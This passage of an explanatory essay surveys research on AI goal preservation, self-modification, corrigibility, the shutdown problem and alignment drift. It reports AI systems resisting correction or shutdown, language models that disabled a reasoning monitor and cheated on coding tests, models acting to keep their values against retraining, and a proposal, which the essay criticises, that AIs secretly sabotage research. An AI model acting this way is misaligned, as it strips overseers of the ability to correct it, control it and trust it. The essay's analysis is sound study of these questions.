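The agent could instead prove something weaker, that if its own reasoning is reliable, its successor's is too. But a rule that lets an agent act on such a proof can lead to what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. For example, an agent's only goal might be that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its later self will either press it or have a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the goal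 will be achieved either way, so it doesn't need to press the button now. Each later self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

The agent in this story fails to press the button because it trusts its successor to do so, not because it wants to avoid pressing it. The successor passes the job on for the same reason. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Löbian obstacle prevents this, since an agent that can't trust its later self has to press the button immediately. A solution to either problem must therefore avoid bringing back the other.

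The simplest partial solution is a countdown, in which each agent uses a formal system that can prove the reliability of the slightly weaker system its successor uses. An agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites this way, far fewer than a billion.

Fallenstein and Soares also report a more promising result, in which each system in an endless series can trust the next one. The trust covers only claims that a condition holds at every step, and a computer must be able to check the condition for any given step. One such condition is "up to step n, the AI has not destroyed the world". An agent that needs no other kind of trust can justify any number of rewrites. The claim that somebody will eventually press the button doesn't have this form, which blocks the argument for putting it off.

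According to *Vingean Reflection*, a later discussion of the open problems, researchers have found constructions that avoid both the obstacle and the paradox. The researchers were still dissatisfied with these constructions, but had not explained very clearly what more they wanted. The obstacle therefore looks more like a warning about one simple way of trying to guarantee safe self-modification than a proof that such modification is impossible.

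### Systems that do not act on proofs

Real AIs have limited memory and time, but that alone doesn't remove the problem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. Reasoning with probabilities makes a bigger difference. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is 99.9 per cent confident in its successor doesn't need a proof that the successor is always right.

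Armstrong did not show that such an agent would keep its design. Demski and colleagues used updateless decision theory to sketch some results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. In this theory, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

In the easiest case, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. For every plan that involves self-modification, there is another that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron, or it could pretend to and then behave as the rewired robot would have. If outcomes depend only on behaviour, both plans have the same value, so the agent never prefers to modify itself. Outcomes depend on more than behaviour when a rival can read the agent's code, as in the bargains that Miller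 and colleagues studied.

Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with this result, because an agent that has already planned every action doesn't need to trust a successor. They also proved a version in which the agent makes its choices one at a time. They had to assume that a self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation, and that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew what it would choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They describe the theorems as sketches and the limits on self-modification as severe.

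Using probabilities doesn't solve everything either, because the procrastination paradox requires only that an agent trust its successor too much. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and others, which used probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle, ran into the paradox in almost the same form.

MIRI thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. Today's language models don't, and their developers judge a new model by testing it, so Löb's theorem is not their main difficulty. The Vingean principle still applies, because the developers have to judge a system that may be cleverer than they are. The compounding formula also applies, though they can estimate its ε only roughly.

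Proof may still be useful for part of the job. Programmers often prove that a faster piece of code gives the same results as a slower one, and they can do this without a system that proves its own reliability. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that such checks are becoming practical for programs that rewrite themselves. A language model can propose a change and a proof that the change follows a stated rule. A small program that people trust then checks the proof and accepts or rejects the change.

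In one of Amin's examples, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. A change may add new abilities but must leave existing ones as they were. The checker accepted a change that gave a meaning to the expression (2 3 4), making it evaluate to 24, the product of the three numbers, while the sum of 1 and 2 remained 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. The system can even modify the checking rules, but only if another checker one level up approves.

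This is close to the guarantee that Yudkowsky wanted, since it covers the program and not the world. It works because people can state exactly what the interpreter must preserve. Nobody can yet write down the corresponding rule for a language model, whose goals are somewhere in billions of weights. A proof that the new weights produce grammatical sentences would not show that the model's goals still included the welfare of the people who read them.

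### Would an AI refuse to take the risk?

Salib predicts that AIs would decline to improve themselves, partly because he doubts that they could control a successor's goals much more easily than people can. Suppose people train an AI by rewarding it for making paperclips, and the AI trains its successor with the same reward. The AI may have come to value bending metal, because that earned the reward, while the successor might discover casting and come to value that instead. The AI would regard this as a disaster, even though the successor would make more paperclips.

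Salib gives the real example of an AI that learned to open chests in a virtual world. It needed a key for each chest, and in training there were always more chests than keys. When experimenters gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had learned to value keys for their own sake. An AI that wanted to pass on a goal like this would first have to find it in its own weights.

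He expects AIs to see the danger in time to pause, because he thinks they will gain easier abilities before harder ones. Understanding that a successor might have different goals takes only a general grasp of goals and agents, which most people have. Improving an AI also takes expert knowledge of machine learning, and giving the improved AI the right goal is harder still. The AI would therefore pause at the stage when, in Yudkowsky's picture, it keeps making changes whose effects it can't control.

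But an AI that knows successors can go wrong may still misjudge whether a particular one will. Take the AI that can make 100 paperclips, or 200 if an upgrade leaves its goal intact. If the real risk of losing the goal is 80 per cent and the AI estimates it at 30 per cent, it will expect 140 paperclips and go ahead, although the true average is 40. The chance of such a mistake grows with the number of AIs. If ten AIs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that an upgrade is safe, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead.

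Even an AI that estimates the risk correctly may accept it so many times that it almost certainly loses its goal. Suppose an AI cares only about paperclips, and each upgrade doubles the number it can make but has a 1 per cent chance of producing a successor with a different goal. Each upgrade multiplies the expected number of paperclips by 1.98, so the AI accepts them all. The chance that the original goal has survived is 37 per cent after 100 upgrades and below 1 per cent after 500.

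A Friendly AI would have less reason to take such risks. Each further doubling of its abilities can bring people only a limited benefit, and they would lose a great deal if its goal changed. It would do well to stop modifying itself early, if its designers had given enough weight to the harm a bad successor could do.

Other AIs may not care about the risk. Salib's argument applies to an AI with lasting goals that a successor could frustrate. An AI that wants only to finish its current research task can build a more capable AI without caring what that AI will want. Salib accepts that people might improve AI using narrow systems that are unaware of their own situation. He calls this a serious danger, but his argument doesn't cover it.

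People can also improve an AI that would rather stay as it is. Salib acknowledges that competition drives companies and countries to keep developing more capable AI despite the risks. He thinks AIs might find it easier to agree to hold off, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to show each other their code. They might even stop people from building more capable AIs by corrupting research data, adding bugs to programs or damaging hardware.

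Salib says this could save humanity from itself. It would also mean that AIs were secretly sabotaging the people responsible for them, and an AI whose goal was slightly wrong would have the same reason to sabotage any attempt to correct it. A Friendly AI that doubted its successor could more simply tell its programmers that it might make a mistake and ask them to check the new version before anyone switched it on, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2001.

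## Goals that change meaning as the AI learns

An AI could copy its goal into every successor without error and still end up doing something quite different, because it understands the goal through its picture of the world, which changes as it learns.

Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines programmers who tell a Friendly AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Later it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. This is an ontological crisis, and the AI could respond in several ways:

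- It could take the goal literally. No plan will get a soul into heaven, so every plan scores zero and the AI has no reason to prefer one to another.
- It could decide that the goal was about the kind of life that was supposed to lead to heaven, and go on encouraging compassion.
- It could keep its old estimate that, say, 60 per cent of people go to heaven when they die, and count every death as 0.6 of a success. It would then want as many people as possible to be born and die.

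Wanting to keep its goal doesn't help the AI choose. It would have to compare these readings by its current goal, and by that standard they are all equally bad, because no successor will get a soul into heaven whichever reading it adopts. The theorem on goal preservation doesn't settle the matter either, because Everitt and colleagues defined goals over an agent's actions and observations, which a new theory of the world doesn't change.

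Tegmark thinks the same could happen to any goal based on our present understanding, such as making human life as meaningful as possible. In his view, the only goals we can program today that are sure to stay well defined are physical quantities such as energy or entropy, and we have no reason to think humans would survive if an AI maximised one of them. He sets a very high standard by asking for a goal that ranks every possible arrangement of the particles in the universe. We kept the concept of a person after discovering cells and atoms, without any such ranking. But a powerful AI could create situations in which even this concept becomes unclear, for example by making a thousand exact copies of someone's mind.

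He also compares the AI's goal to the goal evolution built us for, passing on our genes. People who understand this use contraceptives anyway, and Tegmark suggests that an AI that understood itself might find protecting human values just as banal. This comparison is weaker, because people never had the goal of passing on their genes. They had only desires that used to serve it, and they still act on those desires. The example shows that a process like evolution can fail to instil a goal, but not that an agent will drop a goal it really has.

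### Carrying a goal into a new model

Scientific concepts are also at risk. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an AI whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The AI knows classical physics and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

A designer could avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of the AI's sensor readings, which mean the same thing under any theory. De Blanc rejected this because people care about the world, and an AI that cares only about a signal may tamper with the signal. He instead looked for a way to translate the goal into the AI's new theory.

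His method matches each state in the new model with one or more states in the old one, and gives each match a probability. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states that match it:

U(new state) = Σ P(old state | new state) × U(old state)

To find good matches, a program also builds a second translation, from the old model back to the new. It then checks whether each model can reproduce the other's predictions. For example, it translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also give similar predictions of what the AI will see. The program adds up the mismatches and searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total.

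De Blanc tried this on an AI in a corridor. The AI can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five. The best of ten searches gave these matches:

| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Value |
|---|---|---|
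| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The AI therefore walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect, though the old goal didn't strictly require this. "The right end" and "three steps from the left end" are the same square in a corridor of four squares, but different squares in a corridor of five. The method picks the right end largely because the AI can see when it is there. The method would have less information to work with if the goal concerned something the AI had never been able to observe, such as a soul.

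The search also stopped at different answers on different runs, so if an AI relied on a single run, its new goal might have depended on which run it used. De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for simple models with a fixed list of states, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones. Still, the method shows that translating a goal is a separate task from preserving it, and that somebody has to choose the rule for translating it.

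### When an AI thinks about its own goals

An AI may also change its goals by reflecting on them. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a trained AI would probably find conflicts among its preferences and want to resolve them. It could only do so using the preferences it already had. If these were alien to us, the result would very likely be alien too.

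Small accidents, such as the order in which an AI thinks about its drives, could decide which preferences win. Suppose that training has left the traffic program with three drives that form a loop, like the preferences among cities in Omohundro's example. It puts safety before speed, speed before obeying the engineers, and obeying the engineers before safety. If it first thinks about the cases where safety beats speed and speed beats obedience, it may settle on safety as its highest goal. If it starts with the cases where speed beats obedience and obedience beats safety, speed will come first and safety last.

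Yudkowsky and Soares say they know several people who trace their personal philosophy to a single thought they had one day at about age six. These people doubt they would have had the same thought later, or that it would have had the same effect. Their accounts are weak evidence, because nobody can rerun a childhood without the thought, and people with very different formative experiences often end up with similar values.

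Their example of curiosity is stronger. An impulse to explore is a crude substitute for working out what information is worth. Once an AI can calculate that, it may remove the impulse, unless it also values being curious. A designer could give an AI some human values and still see it discard them for this reason.

Many people hope that an intelligent AI would reflect on its flawed goals and repair them. People sometimes do this. Some who once saw no reason to care about slavery came to think it mattered, and it is hard to describe this change as merely finding a better means to an old end. In 2001, Yudkowsky had considerable hope of this kind. He thought a well-designed AI could correct its programmers' moral mistakes, so that different teams would all end up with much the same Friendly AI. He reasoned that moral views depend partly on factual beliefs and standards of reasoning, both of which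 a more intelligent mind can improve. Even then, he thought the AI would need some correct moral content to start from.

Factual errors and bad goals are different kinds of flaw, which is a problem for the hopeful view. An AI that keeps making wrong predictions has a reason to improve them, whatever its goals are. But if it wants to bake 300-metre cheesecakes, it will approve of that goal on reflection, because the goal leads to more cheesecakes. People who changed their minds about slavery presumably started from something such as sympathy or a dislike of arbitrary exceptions. Anyone who expects an AI to improve its values therefore has to show that it starts with something similar, and that this will outweigh its other drives.

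The pessimists also have to show that small differences in starting values grow during reflection. This doesn't follow from the fact that reflection depends on its starting point. The differences may shrink, as they do when two people with slightly different views discuss the same evidence. To settle this for a particular kind of AI, researchers could start many copies with slightly different values, let them reflect, and measure whether their values moved closer together or further apart.

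### The green cars

Yudkowsky's remedy in 2001 was to make the AI uncertain about its final goal. He distinguished three ways in which an AI could think of what it was trying to achieve. For the car-painting AI in *What is Friendly AI?*, they would be:

1. Whatever its stored goal says. The AI could then change the stored goal to something easier and count that as success, which is wireheading.
2. Green cars. The AI has no reason to tamper with its stored goal, but it will also resist its programmers.
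3. Cars of the right colour, which is probably green.

He wanted the third, because the right colour is then a fact outside the AI, which the AI can be wrong about.

Suppose that the factory is about to paint 1,000 cars and the programmers want to switch from green to red. An AI with green cars as its fixed goal compares two futures:

Allow the change: 0 green cars

Prevent the change: 1,000 green cars

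It will prevent the change if it can.

Now suppose that the AI is 90 per cent sure that green is the right colour and thinks that otherwise it is red. It also has beliefs about how reliable the programmers are. In a similar example, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers will object to something right only once in 10,000 cases, and to something wrong nine times in ten. Out of 100,000 cases, green is then right in 90,000, and the programmers object in 9 of them. It is wrong in the other 10,000, and they object in 9,000. When the AI hears an objection, the probability that red is right becomes 9,000 / 9,009, or 99.9 per cent. It now expects:

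Keep painting green: 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 car of the right colour

Switch to red: 0.999 × 1,000 = 999 cars of the right colour

The AI switches. Even before the programmers have objected to anything, it also has a reason to protect their ability to correct it. If it disconnects their keyboard, it will paint every car green and can expect 900 to be right. If it leaves the keyboard connected, it can expect about 990 to be right, because the programmers will catch most of the cars for which green is wrong.

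All this works only if the right colour is something the programmers know about and could be mistaken about. If "the right colour" only means "whatever the programmers type", the AI can succeed by painting the cars green and making the programmers type "green". Yudkowsky warned that a careless design of this kind would fail in the same way as a fixed goal, and that calling a number in the goal system a probability doesn't make it one.

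An uncertain goal would also help in an ontological crisis. The AI could treat "souls in heaven" as a poor description of something its programmers wanted, and ask them what that was. But they may not know, and the AI would still need a usable concept of what a programmer wants.

The AI must also trust its programmers. It believes them partly because they told it they were reliable. Yudkowsky thought this circular reasoning was harmless as long as the programmers were reliable, and that their ordinary mistakes would only make the AI a little less confident in them. A deliberate lie about something basic could be far worse, because the AI might then doubt nearly everything they had taught it, including how to detect lies.

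### Stability or correction

Fixing an AI's goal firmly enough to prevent drift also makes the goal hard to repair if it was wrong from the start, but if the goal is open to revision, someone may revise it badly. Holtman points out that an AI that learns its goal from people's corrections has a reason to manipulate people into making corrections that make the goal easier to satisfy. One bad correction could also make the AI less likely to accept others.

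Which risk is greater depends on how good the first attempt is. Suppose that corrections would repair 90 per cent of wrong goals but spoil 5 per cent of right ones. If the designers have an 80 per cent chance of getting the goal right at first, locking it in keeps the chance at 80 per cent, while leaving it open to correction raises it to 94. If they start with a 99 per cent chance, leaving it open lowers this to 95. On these figures, they should lock in the goal only if they are more than about 95 per cent sure of it. They should also allow for the possibility that a goal that seems right today rests on a mistake about the world, as with Tegmark's AI.

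### What work on corrigibility has settled

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned an idea much like the one behind the uncertain goal into a theorem. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10:

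Carry out the plan: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switch itself off: 0

Let the human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If the human always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by letting the human decide, and it does strictly better whenever it thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The incentive to let the human decide weakens as the robot becomes surer about the plan or less sure of the human. In this example, the robot will let the human decide as long as it expects mistakes in fewer than 40 per cent of cases. If it becomes 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, it will do so only if it expects mistakes in fewer than 1 per cent. Sometimes we want this incentive to be weak. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

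Uncertainty also protects people only from errors that the AI considers possible. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and willing to learn. But it will resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the goal.

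Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one game out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot values the bad outcome at 54. Nothing it learns can then make the risky action look bad, so it ignores an order to shut down. It loses 50 points in 5 per cent of games, or 2.5 on average, which is more than it can gain in the others. A robot with a built-in rule to obey shutdown orders did better, until Carey gave it a route that avoided the place where the human could give the order.

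Soares and colleagues wanted an AI that would accept shutdown even if its goal was wrong. They set five requirements: the AI should shut down when people press a shutdown button, not prevent them from pressing it, not cause them to press it, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. They found no design that met all five and called the problem "wide-open".

The second and third requirements conflict, as Holtman's simulated car factory shows. When the agent earned 2 points for each petrol car before the button press and 1.5 for each electric car afterwards, it spent some of its capacity lobbying people to press the button later. When electric cars earned 2.5 points, it lobbied them to press it earlier. It left them alone only when both kinds of car earned 2 points. Holtman's solution is for the agent to calculate the balancing reward itself when people press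 the button. He proved that this design meets all five requirements in a large class of artificial worlds without hostile forces. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the guarantee to agents that see only part of their world and can copy themselves. It does this by keeping a small set of safety values separate from the ordinary goal and ranking them above it.

Hudson (2025) proposes a different method in *Corrigibility Transformation*. Suppose the car-painting AI expects 100 points if it paints green and refuses correction, 95 if it first takes the time to cut the keyboard cable, and 60 if it paints and accepts correction. Hudson gives the AI a way to refuse that takes no time, so it has no reason to cut the cable. He then rewards each action as if the AI had refused, and adds a small bonus, say 1 point, if it accepts. Painting and accepting now earns 101, the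 highest score. The AI must care only about the reward for its present action, or it would have a reason to protect its future rewards. Hudson proved that the method works for nearly any goal and does not reduce performance until a correction arrives.

He also tested the idea on three language models with coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it found that they planned to cheat. When the models had the goal of passing and knew how to disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of runs. When their instructions stated the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1 per cent of runs, leaving themselves open to shutdown, but they still cheated in 92 per cent. Hudson acknowledges that a corrigible AI may do a lot of damage before anyone corrects it, and that whoever controls the corrections could use it for their own ends.

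In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the problem is as hard as the literature suggests. A well-known theorem by Elliott Thornley shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will stop people from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but once he tells the dog to drop it, the dog would rather drop it. Similarly, an AI that is asked to shut down learns that carrying on may be dangerous, and if it gives some weight to human wishes, it has a reason to comply.

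This is a good reply for an AI whose goal is roughly right, but it doesn't help with Carey's robot, which mistakes the worst outcome for the best. Thorstad also objects that some remedies can make an AI do less good. One method trains agents to have no preference between long and short runs, so that they won't resist shutdown. These agents choose the two equally often, even when a long run would let them do far more good.

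The proofs concern agents whose designers can write down a goal and attach safety values to it, but developers of language models must train them to be corrigible. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Paul Christiano argues that this could work because corrigibility corrects its own errors, so training that rewards deference would tend to make it stable. If he is right, an AI's openness to correction could be as durable as a fixed goal. Others fear that training will produce models that protect whatever goals they have, and no result yet shows which view is right.

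## Whether trained language models keep their values

Most arguments about goal preservation concern an agent that consults its goal before changing anything. A language model has no written goal to consult, only whatever values its training produced, so we first have to ask whether it has the kind of goal these arguments assume.

### Must an advanced AI have a fixed goal?

In *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022) objected to an assumption made in much writing on AI alignment, that an AI has one final goal, which is a fixed part of its structure. On this view, an outer loop, which nostalgebraist calls a wrapper, selects which of the AI's abilities to use to serve that goal. An AI whose final goal is to make paperclips may be excellent at chess, but its chess routine aims at checkmate and contains nothing about paperclips. The wrapper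 only determines when to play, and nothing that happens inside the chess routine can alter the final goal.

nostalgebraist accepted that an AI with this structure would try to keep its goal, as Gandhi would refuse the pill. But nobody had explained why training would produce the structure. Humans outstripped the other apes without it. They plan across every part of their lives, yet their goals change over time, and they often welcome the change. An AI might likewise have powerful general abilities that it puts to different uses at different times. It might have moral doubts and listen to arguments, which an AI with a wrapper would not do if listening could change its goal. nostalgebraist thought that this could make the difference between the end of the world and humans merely losing their place as the dominant species.

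Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that goals may start out unstable and then settle, because a mind that keeps pushing in one direction gets more done. His example is Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice wants to cure herself or chain the werewolf up. If one of them keeps turning a switch on and the other keeps turning it off, both waste their effort, and both would do better with a single compromise goal. This is a good reason to expect stability when the goals conflict directly and the conflict wastes a lot of effort, although we can't predict from it which goal will win. It is a weaker reason when a mind can pursue its goals at different times without one interfering with another, as people usually do with work and hobbies.

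The AI researcher Quintin Pope went further than nostalgebraist. He argued that a learning system has a range of values, that different situations bring out different ones, and that the range changes with experience. Sometimes a system's existing values even give it a reason to adopt a new one. For example, someone with ordinary decency may have no idea which charity to support and take up utilitarianism to decide. When it recommends things their older values forbid, they restrict it until the two fit. On this account, a system resists having its old values overthrown but can still add new ones, so a weaker version of the Gandhi argument survives. Friendliness also becomes a matter of degree, since an AI could share human values in most situations and lack them in a few.

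In experiments, some language models have acted to keep their current values when they expected retraining to change them, so the Gandhi argument applies at least partly to trained systems.

### How far models now build their successors

The seed AI of 2001 was supposed to rewrite its own code. The closest equivalent today is a company whose models do much of the work on the next model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that its Claude models wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026.

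A model can write the code for the next model without deciding what that model should value. People at the laboratories still choose which problems to work on. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement. Nearly all of them concern systems that improve against a standard fixed from outside, such as a set of software tests, while people audit the results. Very few systems can also change the standard.

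A model's values could therefore change even if it does not understand its own weights. Developers may train it further, its output may become training data for another model, or it may edit the instructions, notes and tools it will use later.

### Does alignment cool like a warm pot?

In November 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examined what they called the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. An AI is aligned if it has the values its developers intended. According to the hypothesis, an aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if its developers keep using the same imperfect tests to select AIs that look aligned.

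They illustrate it with an imaginary agent that has a long-term memory and learns on the job for months. Its attitudes shift as it learns, and at first the developers notice and reverse the changes through training. As it becomes more intelligent, it starts to hide the changes. The developers then turn to lie detectors and adjust the training until the detectors stop flagging lies. Each round corrects only the agents that are caught, so the misaligned agents that remain are increasingly the ones that no detector can find.

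The argument for the hypothesis comes from thermodynamics. When a warm pot sits in a cold room, the fast molecules are all in one place, which is a rare arrangement, and random motion spreads the heat through the room. Alignment also needs a particular arrangement of weights and memories, so chaotic changes should tend to destroy it. This argument reverses the cup comparison by making the aligned AI the ordered state, but an AI's values involve nothing like the dispersed heat that makes the cup's odds so extreme.

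Selection can maintain a language model's values for as long as it lasts, so Clymer and colleagues had to explain why it would not last indefinitely. They point to reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. If developers train against the same reward model for too long, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's flaws, for example by using high-scoring words such as "wedding" and "family". Developers therefore limit the number of training steps. Slow drift might similarly lead a language model to exploit the flaws in a fixed lie detector.

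Suppose that developers run 10,000 agents, that each aligned agent has a 2 per cent chance of drifting in any month, and that tests catch 95 per cent of those that drift. The developers replace the ones they catch with aligned copies. In the first month 200 agents drift and the tests miss 10 of them. Nobody removes those 10, and more join them every month. Half of the population will be misaligned after about 690 months, or after about 69 months if the tests catch only half of the agents that drift.

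This calculation assumes that all the agents drift equally easily. Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents that differed in how easily they drifted. Agents that frequently drifted were usually caught, so the population came to consist of agents that seldom drifted. The aligned share fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it fell about as much between 100 and 1,000 steps as between 10 and 100. But the result depended on the starting mix. When few of the original agents were slow to drift, a lot of misalignment went uncaught before selection could favour them.

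Clymer and colleagues also built a toy model of training with four adjustable numbers, including the AI's alignment and the bias of the detector that measures it. Random events occasionally pushed the AI towards misalignment. When the detector picked this up, training corrected the AI but also biased the detector slightly towards overstating alignment, because either change improved the score. They compare this to hammering a nail into a box on a slippery floor, where every blow drives the nail in and also pushes the box away. Over time the detector reported full alignment while actual alignment fell. When they added a penalty for distorting the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero. A real model might face such a penalty if the detector relied on internal representations that the model also needed for its work.

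Clymer and colleagues raised a serious objection to their own comparison. An AI that is misaligned but passes every test is also in a rare state, and random motion explains why a rare state decays into a common one, but not why it would decay into another rare one. Their comparison therefore depends on what they call the counting argument, the claim that far more goals are compatible with hiding misalignment than with being aligned, because an AI with almost any goal could have a reason to look aligned. They knew of no test of this claim.

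The limited evidence mostly counts against the hypothesis. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, did not train it to be harmless or honest, yet its written reasoning appears mostly benign. The misbehaviour that Clymer and colleagues had seen in other models usually resembled the behaviour of a character in the training text or something that training had rewarded. They concluded that the hypothesis is "probably false" for current language-model agents, although it might describe more powerful ones better. Even if it is true, developers may invent new tests faster than drifting models get past the old ones.

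Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment. They fine-tuned finished models, training them further on new examples, and then gave them dilemmas by email. In one, a model had to choose between an accurate assessment of a law on AI off-switches and a misleading one that would protect its own freedom to operate. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model hardly drifted. In GPT-4o-mini, misaligned choices became more common and then less common again, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. The researchers called the results inconclusive. The experiment recorded only what the models chose in imaginary situations, so it gave no direct evidence about their values.

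### A second law for AI goals

Fadli (2025), in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, makes a much stronger claim. According to Fadli, misalignment grows in any AI that learns by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce an error score, unless somebody works continuously against it. The AI has some probability p(gᵢ) of pursuing each goal gᵢ on a list of n possible goals. Fadli calls the following quantity its ethical entropy:

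S = −Σ p(gᵢ) ln p(gᵢ)

S ranges from 0, when the AI is certain to pursue one particular goal, to ln n, when all n goals are equally likely. For a traffic program with a 90 per cent chance of pursuing fewer accidents and a 10 per cent chance of pursuing fewer journeys, S is about 0.325.

This formula measures how scattered the AI's goals are, not whether they are the right ones. A program certain to maximise accidents has an entropy of 0, the same as one certain to minimise them. Fadli mentions that zero entropy means perfect alignment only if the single goal is the intended one, but the law itself omits this condition. So even with a correct proof that entropy rises, we would know little about the outcome people fear most, in which an AI settles firmly on a bad goal.

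Fadli's proof also assumes what it needs to prove. Fadli divides the change in entropy into a part from the direction of training and a part from random noise, and states that the noise always adds entropy on average. Fadli then gives an equation in which entropy grows at a rate σ, assumed never to be negative, and alignment work reduces entropy. The conclusion that entropy cannot fall without alignment work depends on that assumption about σ. Fadli refers to a supplement for the full derivation.

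The entropy of an AI's goals does not always increase, so no derivation could prove that it does. Suppose that the traffic program's 90 per cent depends directly on one weight, and that noise is equally likely to move the figure to 95 or to 85 per cent. The entropy becomes either 0.199 or 0.423, for an average of 0.311, down from 0.325. If all the goals are equally likely, the entropy is already at its maximum, so noise that makes them unequally likely must reduce it. Training can also reduce the entropy by making an AI pursue one goal more consistently, whether the goal is good or bad.

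Fadli then solved the equation numerically, 20 times without alignment work and 20 times with it. Fadli reports this as a simulation of a language model with 7 billion parameters, but it contained no language model. Entropy rose from 0.32 to an average of 1.69 (standard deviation 1.08) without alignment work and fell to zero with it. The equation was bound to give this kind of result, so the simulation can't confirm the equation.

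In Fadli's results, entropy rose by 0.80 when noise was the only source of growth, by 0.57 when gaming of the reward was the only source, and by 1.37 with both. Fadli suggests that the two sources reinforce each other, but 1.37 is exactly the sum of the separate increases. Fadli also reports a significance test statistic of 14.2, but 20 trials with a standard deviation of 1.08 should give one of about 7 in magnitude. Fadli acknowledges that researchers still need to measure the effect in real models, so the law is not yet supported by evidence about their values or behaviour.

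### Models that revise their own answers

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, did use a real model, the small open model Qwen3-8B. They gave it 189 tasks, 63 each in programming, school mathematics and truthful question answering. After each answer, a program assessed the result and wrote a new prompt asking for a better one, for up to 20 cycles. To measure drift, they compared each later answer with the first:

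Drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each part ranges from 0 (no change) to 1. "Distribution" compares the spread of recent answers with the original spread, and "structure" covers features such as length and lists. The weights and the alarm level of 0.44 came from trial runs in which people had judged whether an answer had drifted. Average drift was 0.32 in programming, 0.33 in mathematics and 0.35 in truthfulness. It rose in the first few cycles and then mostly levelled off. Quality scores improved by 18 per cent in programming, 17 per cent in mathematics and 4 per cent in truthfulness.

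The result has little to do with goals, although it looks reassuring. The model's weights never changed, so the "self-improvement" consisted only of asking the same model again with different prompts. The index also can't distinguish a better answer from a changed aim. Suppose the model replaces a short, wrong program with a long, correct one, and the index's four parts come to 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5. The drift is 0.48, enough to set off the alarm, although the model has only fixed a bug.

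The design also makes low drift likely, because one of the stopping rules ended a run when drift passed the alarm level. There were no comparison runs without safeguards. The published figures for how often the process settled within the limit are inconsistent. One passage gives 27.5 per cent of tasks and another gives 91.5 per cent. The most useful finding may be the 170 breaches of the rules for truthful answers, 91 of which were fabrications. There were no breaches in programming or mathematics, where a program can easily check the rules. Sahoo and colleagues measured behaviour throughout.

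### Models that write their own instructions

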